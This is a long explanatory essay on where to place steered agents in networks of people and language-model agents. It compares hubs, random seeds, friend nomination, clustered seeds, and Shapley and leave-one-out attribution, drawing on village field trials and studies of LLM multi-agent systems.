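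### When one contact is not enough

All of this assumes that one informed neighbour can be enough. Akbarpour and colleagues warn that random seeding performs poorly when people adopt only after several neighbours have. If an operator steers a random 5% of agents, an agent with ten contacts has a 40% chance of having at least one steered contact, a 9% chance of having at least two, and only a 1% chance of having at least three.

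In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told each agent how many of the accounts it followed supported a political post, and asked whether it would share the post. The agents ran on Mistral 7B, a small open model. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared, it shared at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 152 contacts became more likely than not to share once 12 to 18 of those contacts (8 to 12%) had shared. Random seeds can therefore still lead a hub to share through its neighbours, but only once a dozen or more of those neighbours have shared.

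The researchers then ran full cascades among 1,000 agents, starting from random seeds. On a network with hubs, a post needed seeds making up 5.6% to 14.7% of the population to reach half the agents. Their theory, which closely matches the simulations, predicts that the tipping point is a fixed share of the population. A larger network therefore needs proportionally more seeds, whereas in the cascade model a handful of seeds is enough for a network of almost any size.

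The post "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" spread much more easily than the other three. Agents with three contacts shared it 82% of the time after one contact had, compared with at most 23% for the others. On a sparse network where agents averaged two links, seeding 1.6% of agents was enough for the post to reach 73% of them. So the finding that a few more seeds can make up for not having a map may hold for one behaviour and fail for another in the same population of agents. Baumann and Starnini did not try placing seeds at hubs, so their experiment can't show how many fewer seeds they would have needed with a map.

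Steering several leaves instead of the hub can also fail when agents are stubborn. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, with every prior at 0 and an anchor weight of 0.2, fixing the hub of the 1,000-leaf star at 1 holds every leaf at 0.80, as it did in the smaller star. Fixing six leaves at 1 moves the hub only to 0.013 and the other leaves to about 0.01. Six leaves nearly matched the hub in the cascade, but they have almost no effect here because the hub averages 1,000 neighbours, and the other 994 keep returning to their priors.

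Central seeding has a larger advantage when the process stops early. After one round on the star, a seeded hub has informed half the leaves, while seeded leaves have informed at most the hub. When Akbarpour and colleagues simulated the spread of news about microfinance in Indian villages, random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to match central seeding after one or two rounds, but always fewer than 7 after four. Small teams of language models may answer after only a few messages, and they have less room for extra seeds, because five seeds are a small share of a village but most of a team of eight.

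Finally, a map is more useful for stopping something from spreading than for spreading a good habit. In a star network, protecting the hub from an infection saves nearly every agent, while protecting a few random leaves saves almost none besides those leaves.

### A random agent's neighbour

One rule that needs only a little network data is to pick a person at random, then seed one of that person's contacts. Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2020) call this one-hop targeting in *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks*, and other researchers call it friend nomination. It relies on the friendship paradox, which is that a random person's friend has, on average, more friends than a random person.

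The five-agent star shows why. The hub has four links and each leaf has one, so the average agent has 8/5 = 1.6 links. Now pick an agent at random and move to one of its neighbours. Four times in five the first agent is a leaf, and its only neighbour is the hub. One time in five it is the hub, and the neighbour is a leaf. The neighbour's average number of links is therefore

4/5 × 4 + 1/5 × 1 = 3.4

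The rule finds the hub 80% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, and requires looking at only one agent's contacts. The gain depends on how much the number of links varies between agents. In the earlier network of eight agents, the average number of links held by the chosen agent rises only from 2.5 to 2.9, and in a ring, where every agent has two links, it does not rise.

Nominated friends are less well connected than the top hubs, but they are less likely to be clustered together, because the search starts from random places. That could make them better seeds than the hubs.

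### Trials in villages

In *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015) compared all three rules in 32 villages in rural Honduras with 5,773 participants. They introduced two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water, to 5% of the people in each village. For each product, they tested each rule in nine villages. Every target received the product and four tickets to give to people outside the household. Those people could redeem the tickets at a local shop and then received four more to pass on.

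| First recipients | Times named as a contact (random = 1) | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random villagers | 1.0 | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Nominated friends of random villagers | 1.4 | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Most-named villagers | 2.2 | 61.0% | 55.9% |

Targeting the best-connected villagers worked worst for the vitamins, and the choice of targeting rule made no significant difference for the chlorine. Kim and colleagues suggest that the most popular people formed an echo chamber, and that purifying water needed reinforcement from several contacts because it was a complicated new habit. Both explanations are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

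The vitamin result is also less certain than it looks. Kim and colleagues counted each ticket as a separate observation, although tickets within a village depend on one another. Chin and colleagues argue that the effective sample size could be as small as 32, the number of villages. Eight villages used friend nomination for one product and random targeting for the other, and in three of them Chin and colleagues found that the random targets were better connected than the nominated ones. They propose estimators that would extract more information from such data.

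Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, asked villagers who was good at spreading news instead of following a random link. Their first trial covered 213 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka. In each village, they told three or five households about a raffle that anyone could enter with a free phone call. Villages averaged 8.1 calls when the researchers told random households, 6.9 when they told respected elders, and 11.7 when they told the nominated "gossips". Calls varied so widely between villages that chance could explain the gap between nominees and random households (p = 0.19). The evidence was stronger when the researchers compared villages by whether anyone they told happened to be a nominee (p = 0.04).

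The second trial concerned child immunization in 521 villages in Haryana. In some villages, the researchers asked 17 random households who was good at spreading news, then asked the six people named most often to become ambassadors for monthly vaccination camps. Over a year, about 23 children came to the average camp in these villages, compared with 18 where the ambassadors were random heads of household (p = 0.05). Ambassadors nominated as trusted, or as both trusted and good at spreading news, produced smaller increases that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

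Banerjee and colleagues use this trial to reply to Akbarpour and colleagues. In some villages, a separate program sent text reminders to a random 33% or 66% of the families who had already attended a camp, on average 34 or 68 families. Neither version detectably raised attendance, but six nominees did. Banerjee and colleagues argue that the few-more-seeds result holds only under four conditions: a single contact is enough, the network is dense enough for a giant cluster, people keep spreading the news for long enough, and the number of seeds grows without bound.

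The last condition is too strict for a planner who will accept nearly the best result, since a fixed number of extra seeds is then enough. The comparison with text messages is also confounded by differences in how people were contacted. The ambassadors had agreed in person to take part, and the researchers phoned them every month and asked them to spread the word, while the other parents received a reminder about their own child's next vaccine. The trial shows that contacting many more people can achieve very little if the contact is weak, but not what 34 more ambassadors would have achieved.

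*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports the most useful of these trials for choosing between more seeds and better ones, because the trial varied both the number of seeds and the rule for selecting them. The researchers assigned each of 176 Honduran villages, with 24,702 participants in total, a share of households to visit (0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100%) and a way of choosing them, either at random or by friend nomination. Health workers visited the chosen households for 22 months to teach maternal and child health. The researchers then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice among everyone in the villages.

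For 34 of the 117 outcomes, friend nomination clearly needed fewer households than random selection to reach the same result, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. For example, teaching 32% of households chosen by nomination, or 39% chosen at random, spread the belief that fathers should attend prenatal visits about as widely as teaching every household. Among households that received no visits, the reduction averaged only 1.5 points across 113 outcomes, although it was larger in villages where the researchers had targeted few households. Nomination also tended to help more with outcomes that were easy to teach.

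In these villages, friend nomination was worth using because it cost almost nothing, but an operator who skipped it could have achieved the same result by treating somewhat more households. None of the trials found that the people with the most ties made the best seeds.

### Learning a network by asking its members

Villagers can name good spreaders, which is surprising because they know little about their own networks. Banerjee and colleagues report that 47% of people in similar villages could not even guess whether two of their neighbours had a tie. Their explanation is that people need only count how often they hear news that began with each person.

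Let w be the matrix of probabilities with which each person passes news to each other person. The expected number of times that j hears a given piece of news from i within T rounds is the entry in row i and column j of

w + w² + … + w^T

Summing row i over all listeners gives i's diffusion centrality, the total number of times that people hear i's news. With T = 1, this is i's weighted number of links. If news spreads strongly enough and T is large, every listener's tally becomes proportional to diffusion centrality, even for people the listener has never met. With a small T, listeners overrate the people near them.

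An agent's message history can provide this kind of tally. An operator who owns one agent in a larger system could count how often other agents' results appear in that agent's incoming messages, including results passed on by a third agent, and use the counts to roughly rank agents the operator cannot inspect. This works only if messages name the agent that produced the information. It also identifies agents whose information spreads far, who may not be the agents whose example others follow.

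In some problems, a planner can use the network's structure without identifying the central agents. *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026) studies a planner that sets prices for several activities, such as subsidies for different kinds of research, when each agent's effort makes its neighbours' efforts more worthwhile. The best prices depend on every agent's private costs and position in the network. The planner knows neither, so in each round it polls one random agent, takes a short walk through that agent's neighbourhood, and adjusts the prices slightly based on what it learns. Because the best prices depend on an average over all agents, repeating these small adjustments brings the prices close to the best ones. On a network of 317,080 co-authors, the method came close to the best possible welfare with 316 to 1,572 times fewer exchanges between agents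 than other distributed methods.

The method sets one public price for everybody, so it does not choose a target set. It suits an operator who cannot modify the agents but can change the terms they all work under, such as what a shared service charges them. In *Seeding with Costly Network Information*, Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues analyze algorithms that pick k people as seeds after a limited number of queries about the network. Their framework lets a planner weigh spending on more queries against spending on more seeds.

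### What a map costs among agents

An operator may be able to map its own system with little effort, because the software that delivers messages can log who sent and who read each one, without a survey. The direction of each link matters because the operator wants agents whose messages many others read. Friend nomination should therefore pick a random reader and then one of the agents it reads from.

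The map is incomplete where agents have different owners. Eon can log every call that Buzz makes to a customer's agent, but not the calls that agent makes to others. The operator can still learn something about spillover there. *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments* tests a method that estimates spillover from how outcomes change over time, without data on the network's links. In two large field experiments, its estimates had the same direction on every metric as those from a method that used the network.

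Whether a map is worth making depends on s, the cost of steering one agent, and q, the cost of finding out one agent's contacts. On Passaro and colleagues' uneven network of 10,000 agents, the medians were about 260 agents when steering hubs and 1,600 when steering at random. Mapping the network and steering hubs would therefore cost 10,000q + 260s, while steering at random would cost 1,600s, so the map is worth making if q is below about 13% of s. On their more even network, where the figures are 640 and 1,280, q would have to be below about 6% of s.

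Passaro and colleagues did not test friend nomination, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that committed agents tip the uneven network once they hold about 16% of all link ends, as the results for hubs and random agents suggest. Given how links are distributed in that network, about 810 nominated agents would hold that share. Finding them would take about 890 questions, because some agents would name the same neighbour. The cost is then 890q + 810s. With s = $10, the three rules compare as follows:

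| Cost of learning one agent's contacts | Hubs, full map | Nominated neighbours | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $3,600 | $8,189 | $16,000 |
| $1 | $12,600 | $8,990 | $16,000 |
| $10 | $102,600 | $17,000 | $16,000 |

Steering hubs takes the fewest resources when q is below about 6% of s, steering random agents does when q is above about 89% of s, and nomination does in between. The top row applies to an operator with complete message logs, and the bottom row may apply to one who has to negotiate with another company to see each agent's contacts.

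An operator can also reuse a map. If the links stay the same over ten changes, each change accounts for only a tenth of the mapping work. But many agents may share one prompt template, in which case steering a thousand of them takes about as much work as steering one. The operator then has little reason to choose among them, unless steering too many does harm, as it sometimes can. All these figures are based on median thresholds and on agents that never give way.

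However, an operator cannot always steer more agents by spending more. Suppose the operator can modify only 1,000 of the 10,000 agents, scattered at random. These hold about 10% of the link ends, so by the same estimate, steering all of them would still fail to overturn the typical convention. The random rule needs 1,600 agents, 600 more than the operator can modify.

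## The case for steering neighbouring agents together

An operator who can't steer enough agents to change a whole population can still concentrate the steered agents in one part of it. Three steered agents have little effect on a population of a thousand, but they may be enough to change the few agents that interact with all three. Whether concentrating them is worthwhile depends on how many of an agent's contacts must adopt a behavior before the agent adopts it too.

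### Behaviors that need more than one adopter

News can spread through a single contact, which is called simple contagion. But people often won't take up a behavior that is burdensome, risky or pointless to do alone until several of their contacts have. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy called this complex contagion in a 2007 paper.

In a ring of 20 agents, numbered 1 to 20, each agent is linked to the two nearest agents on either side and adopts a behaviour once two of its four neighbours have. If the operator steers agents 1 and 2, agents 3 and 20 adopt in the first round because each is linked to both. Agent 4 adopts next, because agents 2 and 3 have, and one more agent joins at each end in every round until all 20 have adopted after nine rounds. If the operator steers agents 1 and 11 instead, no agent has more than one steered neighbour, so no other agent ever adopts.

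The second seed works only if it is within four places of the first, so that some agent sees both. Two random seeds meet this condition 42% of the time in a ring of 20, but only 0.8% in a ring of 1,000. Adding more random seeds helps much less here than it did for news. Ten random seeds in the ring of 1,000 still fail about 69% of the time. But steering one random agent and any one of its neighbours always works, and the operator needs only that agent's list of contacts.

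For simple contagion, the advice reverses, because two adjacent seeds need five rounds to convert the ring of 20 and two opposite seeds need only three. A long-distance link also has opposite effects on the two kinds of contagion. Suppose agents 1 and 2 are steered, and agent 3 exchanges its link to agent 2 for a link to agent 12. Simple contagion then finishes in four rounds instead of five, but complex contagion takes 13 instead of nine because agent 3 no longer sees both seeds. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) explains that long links deliver single exposures, which fall below the threshold. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) cites a 2010 experiment in which Centola found the same pattern among people. Behaviour spread faster on clustered networks, where a person's neighbours are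 often linked to one another, than on random ones.

### Seeds with contacts in common

Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, tested this idea in 200 villages in Malawi. The behavior was pit planting, or sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Almost nobody practised it, although it raised the trained farmers' yields by an estimated 44%. Government advisers trained two seed farmers in each village, and the researchers varied how the two were chosen, using each method in 50 villages.

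In one group of villages, the researchers mapped each village's network and picked the two farmers, or seeds, who would spread the practice furthest if others needed about two informed contacts to adopt it. Both seeds were usually central, and they shared many contacts. In the second group, the researchers assumed that one contact was enough, which usually gave one central seed and one on the periphery. In the third, they used the two-contact rule but guessed the links from where people lived. In the last, the advisers chose the seeds as they normally would.

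| Method of choosing the two seeds | Average contacts of each seed | Households linked to both | Villages where anyone else adopted by year 2 | By year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two contacts needed | 17.5 and 13.4 | 18% | 67% | 85% |
| One contact needed | 16.6 and 6.7 | 6% | 58% | 73% |
| Two needed, links guessed from location | 9.5 and 6.3 | 10% | 53% | 73% |
| Advisers' choice | 13.3 and 9.8 | Not reported | 42% | 54% |

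The seeds with the most contacts in common did best, but their lead over the one-contact seeds could be due to chance (p = 0.24 in year 3). They were also the best-connected seeds, so the table doesn't show how much of any advantage came from shared contacts and how much from being central. The location-based seeds offer some evidence on this, because they had fewer contacts than the advisers' choices, yet more of their villages had an adopter by year 3. That difference is only marginally significant.

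Beaman and colleagues also compared individual farmers, which gives more direct evidence. In every village, they worked out whom the other network rules would have picked, so they could compare farmers in similar network positions whose contacts had or had not been trained. In the first year, having two trained contacts made a farmer 8.4 percentage points more likely to have heard of pit planting, and having one made almost no difference. In the second year, two trained contacts raised adoption by 3.9 percentage points and one raised it by 1.2, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The evidence that farmers needed two contacts is therefore fairly good for learning about the practice and weaker for adopting it.

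These results fit Akbarpour and colleagues' warning about random seeding, since a few random seeds are unlikely to have contacts in common. About 18% of farmers reported discussing pit planting with a given trained seed each year. Beaman and colleagues calculate that this is enough for simple contagion to spread, so a lack of conversation does not explain the slow spread.

### Choosing seeds by thresholds

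Agents need not all have the same threshold. Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani (2024), in *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions*, estimated one for each person from their choices in a survey. About 300 people chose among messaging apps, and about 300 others among energy policies. Each option came with a list of features and the percentage of the person's friends or peers who already used or supported it. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much each person cared about the features and about the percentage:

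threshold = resistance / weight on others' choices

Resistance is how much more a person likes the status quo than the option, leaving aside what their contacts do. If it is 2, and having every contact adopt would add 5 to the option's appeal, the person adopts once 40% of their contacts have. A person with negative resistance adopts without any encouragement, and one whose resistance is greater than the appeal all their contacts could add never adopts. For the apps, 61% of person-product pairs fell between these extremes, compared with 20% of person-policy pairs for the energy policies. Most people would support or reject a given policy whatever their peers did, so the placement of seeds could not affect their choice.

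The researchers then gave these thresholds to simulated people on real social networks and compared rules for choosing seeds. When more resistant seeds cost more to recruit, the best rule was to pick the people with the most low-threshold neighbours, though it only slightly outperformed the best centrality rule. When more central seeds cost more, the best rule used a score that combined network position with the estimated thresholds, and most rules based on position alone did worse than choosing at random.

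An operator's costs may fit neither case, because steering an agent doesn't require persuading it. Its neighbours' thresholds therefore matter more than its own. Agents' thresholds are also much easier to measure than a person's, because the operator can ask a model the same question hundreds of times while varying the number of adopting contacts.

### The naming game and critical mass

In some populations, everyone can meet everyone else, so there are no neighbourhoods in which to concentrate seeds. Only the number of committed agents then matters. Researchers usually study this case with the naming game, which Passaro and colleagues later put on networks. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with language models as follows:

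1. A program picks two agents at random from a group of, usually, 24.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of permitted names in random order, and a record of its last five rounds, including both players' choices and the points it earned.
3. Both agents choose a name at the same time.
4. If the names match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
5. Both agents add the round to their records, and the program picks another pair.

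The prompt doesn't mention a wider group, but groups nevertheless settled on a single name.

People did the same in an experiment by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, which paid 194 people in ten online groups to give a pictured face the same name as their partner. Once a group had a convention, the researchers added a committed minority that always used a different name. In the five groups where this minority was below 25%, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five where it was between 25% and 31%, at least 72% were. In one pair of groups, one more committed person was enough to change the outcome. Everyone in a group could meet everyone else (supplementary materials), so the results did not depend on position.

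A short calculation shows why a quarter can be enough. Suppose that each person uses whichever name most of their last 12 partners used, choosing at random if there is a tie. Let c be the committed share, x the share of all choices that use the new name, and f(x) the chance that an ordinary member uses it. When x is steady,

x = c + (1 − c) × f(x)

With c at 20%, x settles at about 21%. Few people happen to meet enough committed members to switch, and those who do soon switch back. As c rises, these temporary converts begin to convert others, and above about 24% the equation no longer has a low solution. The new name then spreads until nearly everyone uses it. In Centola and colleagues' own simulations, large populations tip at 24.3%. They stress that 25% is not a universal figure, partly because the tipping point depends on memory length. With a memory of five partners, the equation gives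 a tipping point of about 17%.

Language models differ from this far more than people did. Ashery and colleagues found critical masses ranging from 2% with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B. These extremes are imprecise because the groups were small: 2% was one agent out of 48, and 67% was 16 out of 24. The Llama 3 agents also remembered only three rounds, but the equation gives about 11% for a memory of that length, so shorter memory probably doesn't fully explain their low critical mass.

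Most of the variation probably comes from preferences that appear only during play. In a game with the names Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose each about equally often in their first round. But agents that had played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, chose M 85% of the time. Agents that had played the same two rounds in reverse order chose Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry made M the "strong" convention, which takes a larger minority to overturn, and Q the "weak" one. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weak convention abandoned it without any committed agents. Differences in strength may also be why some conventions in Passaro and colleagues' simulations took far more hubs to overturn than the typical one.

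Ashery and colleagues also ran the game with random strings as names and with two other prompts, and groups still favoured particular names. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers add that groups developed preferences even when individual agents had none. The random strings make it unlikely that the models were simply recalling games from their training data, as critics argued they might be, but this test can't show that agents would behave the same way in a less game-like task.

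Group size can also change which convention wins. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues found that interaction could strengthen a preference, create one among neutral agents, or lead a group to settle on the word its members individually disfavoured. Larger groups were more predictable. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen to which Aiello belongs, reports that the size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. An operator who tests a change on a ten-agent copy of a much larger system may therefore see the group adopt a convention that would lose in the full system. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that a convention's stability also depends on which alternatives exist.

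### Whether language models need several contacts

Agents in the naming game meet one partner at a time, so these results don't show how an agent responds when several neighbours have adopted at once. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) tested this in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They told Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, that some number of its ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston, and measured the probability that it would accept the forecast too. As that number increased, the probability followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then rising steeply.

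The position of the curve depended heavily on the prompt. Agents became more likely than not to accept a plausible forecast after three endorsements from experts, but needed more than nine from unreliable peers. Agents with a credulous persona accepted after one endorsement, and agents with a sceptical persona never accepted. So whether a behavior needs reinforcement depends partly on the prompt, and an operator who can edit an agent's prompt can change that agent's threshold.

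Banerjee and Moghaddas then put 30 agents on networks with the same number of links. For forecasts that were neither certain to spread nor certain to fail, acceptance spread to an average of 67% of agents on a clustered ring and 43% on a nearly random network. The clustered ring also had an advantage, though a smaller one, with Mistral 7B and with forecasts of commuting times. The experiment varied the links but not the placement of the seeds, so it only indirectly supports steering neighbours together.

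Baumann and Starnini went further and predicted how many seeds a post would need from measurements of single agents. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of m sharing contacts out of k, which took about two million queries per post. This gave f(m, k), the chance that an agent shares when it sees that combination. An agent decides again whenever another contact shares, so the chance that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

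F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For example, if an agent has a 20% chance of sharing after its first contact and a 50% chance after its second, then F is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. The researchers put F into an equation much like the one for the naming game. Here, x is the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. The tipping point is again the seed share at which the low solution disappears.

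On random networks averaging five links per agent, the tipping point varied from 5.9% to 20.6% of agents, depending on the post. The theory closely matched the simulations only when it accounted for how many contacts each agent had. Averaging over agents with few and many contacts led to the false prediction that almost any number of seeds would set off a large cascade on a network with hubs.

This result is strong, but it covers a narrow case. Baumann and Starnini used one small model, four political posts and one prompt, which told agents to maximize engagement. The agents had no memory, so a close match was expected once the measurements covered everything the agents saw. Baumann and Starnini also placed seeds at random on networks with little clustering, where neighbours share few contacts, so the predicted tipping points don't apply to seeds placed together. Both this study and Banerjee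 and Moghaddas's gave agents a count of adopters, whereas an agent in a working team reads messages, and one good argument may persuade it more than several bare endorsements.

### When clustering beats hubs and when it wastes seeds

Suppose 1,000 agents work in 100 teams of ten and talk only within their teams, and the operator can steer 30 agents. If a team's critical mass is 25%, placing one steered agent in each of 30 teams converts nobody, while placing three in each of ten teams converts the other 70 members of those teams. If the critical mass is 10%, one steered agent per team is enough, so spreading the 30 across 30 teams converts 270 others, while placing three per team would make 20 of the 30 redundant.

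Clustering can also fail because the threshold is too high. If each agent in the earlier ring of 20 adopts only after three of its four neighbours have, eight adjacent seeds convert nobody, because the agent just outside either end of the block has only two seeds as neighbours. Placing the eight seeds at positions 1, 4, 7, 10, 13, 16, 19 and 20 instead converts everyone in six rounds. A block of seeds can grow only if the agents just outside it have enough neighbours in the block to meet the threshold.

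Steered agents can sometimes be both hubs and a cluster. If every agent needs two adopting contacts, steering a single hub converts none of its readers, but steering two hubs with the same readers can convert all of them, as Beaman and colleagues' most successful seeds may have done. Such overlap held back Kempe and colleagues' best-connected physicists, but it helps when a behavior needs reinforcement. An operator with a map of the network could therefore rank pairs of agents by how many unsteered agents read both, instead of ranking single agents by how many read each. Passaro and colleagues did not test groups of neighbours, so their results don't show which placement would need fewer committed agents.

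Even when steering a cluster works, the behavior may spread only to nearby agents. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes one run in which a behavior spread among language-model agents from a few initial adopters. It reached 4 of the 14 other agents on a clustered network, compared with 7 on a random network. The clustered network was ahead at first, but its early adopters were all in one area, and the four agents connecting that area to the rest declined to adopt, so the agents beyond them never heard of the behavior. One run can't show how common this is, but it suggests reserving one or two seeds for the agents that link a cluster to its surroundings. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026), a simulation of firms without language models, similarly found that behaviors needing strict reinforcement spread once the seed group was large enough and placed in clusters or at the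 bridges between them.

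## The case for measuring each agent's effect first

Choosing hubs, random seeds or clusters means predicting which agents matter. An operator who can rerun the system can instead change one agent at a time and measure how much the result changes. This only works if the operator tests the same change they plan to make, because an agent the system can't do without may still be one that no new prompt would improve.

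### Two ways to score an agent

Write v(S) for the system's average result when the operator has changed the agents in S and left the others alone. Leave-one-out attribution scores agent i by the effect of changing that agent and nothing else:

leave-one-out score of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

The name comes from the version of the test in which the change is removal. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the gains of a coalition, also takes account of what happens when other agents change. Imagine changing all n agents one at a time in a random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which the result moves when its turn comes:

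Shapley value of i = (1/n) × sum over S of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out agent i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of the same size as S.

The two scores disagree when agents are redundant. Suppose two agents can both look up customer records, and the team scores 1 if at least one of them is working and 0 otherwise. Removing either agent alone doesn't change the team's score, so leave-one-out gives each agent a 0, as if both were useless. The Shapley value averages each agent's effect over every order in which the agents could be removed. Removing the first agent has no effect, and removing the second lowers the team's score by 1. Each agent is second in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 0.5.

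Steering can produce the same pattern. Take two agents, A and B, and score the gain from steering them:

| How steering works | Gain from A alone | Gain from B alone | Gain from both | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If both agents must change, the pair has a critical mass of two, which leave-one-out doesn't detect. If changing either agent is enough, the leave-one-out scores add up to 2, although the total available gain is only 1. The Shapley value is the same in both cases, so an operator who can change only one agent can't use it to determine whether that change will have any effect. An operator who plans to steer two agents should therefore use either score to draw up a shortlist, then test the pairs on it.

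Leave-one-out takes much less computation than an exact Shapley calculation. It requires one run of the unchanged system and one run with each agent left out. For 20 agents, that makes 21 configurations, whereas an exact Shapley calculation requires all 2²⁰, which is over a million.

### Importance depends on the change

*Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computed these scores on four benchmarks. PlanCraft sets crafting tasks from Minecraft, WorkBench sets office tasks such as scheduling and email, BrowseComp-Plus asks research questions about a fixed collection of documents, and LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests. Each team had four or five workers with different roles, all running on GPT-5.4. The workers either had no contact (independent), all talked to one another (decentralized), talked only to an added orchestrator (centralized), or talked to both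 the orchestrator and one another (hybrid).

The researchers made four kinds of change to each agent:

- Removal: they took the agent out and reran the team.
- Imagined removal: a language model estimated how the team would have done without the agent.
- Model replacement: they put GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, in the same role.
- Prompt optimization: they gave the agent a prompt that GEPA, an automatic optimizer, had rewritten.

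Removing the orchestrator affected success much more than replacing its model did. On a scale where 1 is complete success, the orchestrator's Shapley value for removal was between −0.16 and −0.34 in every team that had one, but replacing its model changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03. The Coder on LiveCodeBench, the only agent allowed to edit the program, showed the same pattern. Its Shapley values for removal were about −0.6 in the teams without an orchestrator, but a better prompt gained only 0.02 to 0.03.

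To measure how evenly importance was spread, Lu and colleagues used normalized entropy, which is 0 if one agent has all the importance and 1 if every agent has the same amount. These are the results for PlanCraft:

| Change | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Imagined removal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Model replacement | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
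| Prompt optimization | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In the teams with an orchestrator, importance was concentrated in a few agents when measured by removing agents, and spread more widely when measured by replacing their prompts or models. The teams without an orchestrator did not show this pattern. In the decentralized team, importance was instead concentrated in a few agents when measured by replacing models.

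This weakens the case for steering hubs in task teams. The orchestrator is its team's hub, and removing it confirms that the work depends on it. That is a good reason to protect the orchestrator, as with the root agent in Buzz, but it doesn't show that changing it would improve the team.

Choosing agents by the effect of removing them also led to lower success rates than choosing them by the effect of the new prompt. CG-OPO, an earlier method, uses the Shapley value for removal to decide whose prompt to optimize. With one agent optimized, its average success rate across the benchmarks and structures was 44.2%. Choosing by the leave-one-out effect of the new prompt gave 48.0%, and choosing by the new prompt's Shapley value gave 49.1%. The two Shapley methods differ mainly in whether they test removal or the new prompt, so this difference probably explains most of the five-point gap between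 them.

Optimizing more agents did not always help. On PlanCraft, optimizing three agents gave 44.2% success, compared with 41.5% for optimizing all of them, and used 25% fewer tokens. On LiveCodeBench, two optimized agents did about as well as four (69.8% and 69.3%) with 16% fewer tokens. The PlanCraft gap is only about five tasks in 200, so it is weak evidence that the extra prompts did harm, but better evidence that they were not worth the additional tokens. Across all the teams, the new prompt had a positive effect in only 61% of cases.

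A prompt has to be written before its effect can be measured. GEPA rewrote every agent's prompt before Lu and colleagues scored any of them, so their method reduces how much the system has to be run, but not how many prompts have to be written.

Leave-one-out usually ranked agents much as the Shapley value did, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 depending on the change. The exception was WorkBench, where the correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Two agents there had the same job handling customer records and email, and changing both brought no more gain than changing one. Still, the choice of score made little difference to the final result. When Lu and colleagues changed agents in the order each score recommended and averaged success over every number of changed agents, leave-one-out was only 0.004 below Shapley, against a typical value of 0.38.

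### When the goal changes the ranking

The ranking also depends on what the operator wants to improve. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical team in which a primary care doctor assigns cases to specialists, a lead physician summarizes their discussion, and reviewers check the result. They replaced each agent's GPT-5-mini model with Qwen 3.5 27B and measured accuracy on 100 medical exam questions and performance on 200 ethics questions.

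The agents ranked in almost opposite orders on the two measures. Replacing the specialists' model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 6 points, more than any other replacement. The safety reviewer was an exception, because replacing its model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8.

The researchers then replaced the three agents whose original models hurt the ethics score while adding little to accuracy: the specialists, the triage doctor and the reviewer that archives the doctors' reasoning. The ethics score rose by 4 points, and accuracy did not fall. Removing three agents instead of replacing them lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. The size of the gain is uncertain, because 4 points is about eight answers out of 200 and a language model graded half of the ethics questions. But the reversed ranking suggests that choosing which agents to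 modify by their effect on task success may not improve safety.

### Training some agents and freezing the rest

An operator can write a prompt for every agent and discard most of them, but fine-tuning every agent to see which one benefits most is much less practical. The 2025 survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes systems that train only a leader, a coordinator or a specialist and keep the other agents frozen. Training only one agent takes less data and is more stable, since an agent learns more easily when its teammates are not changing at the same time.

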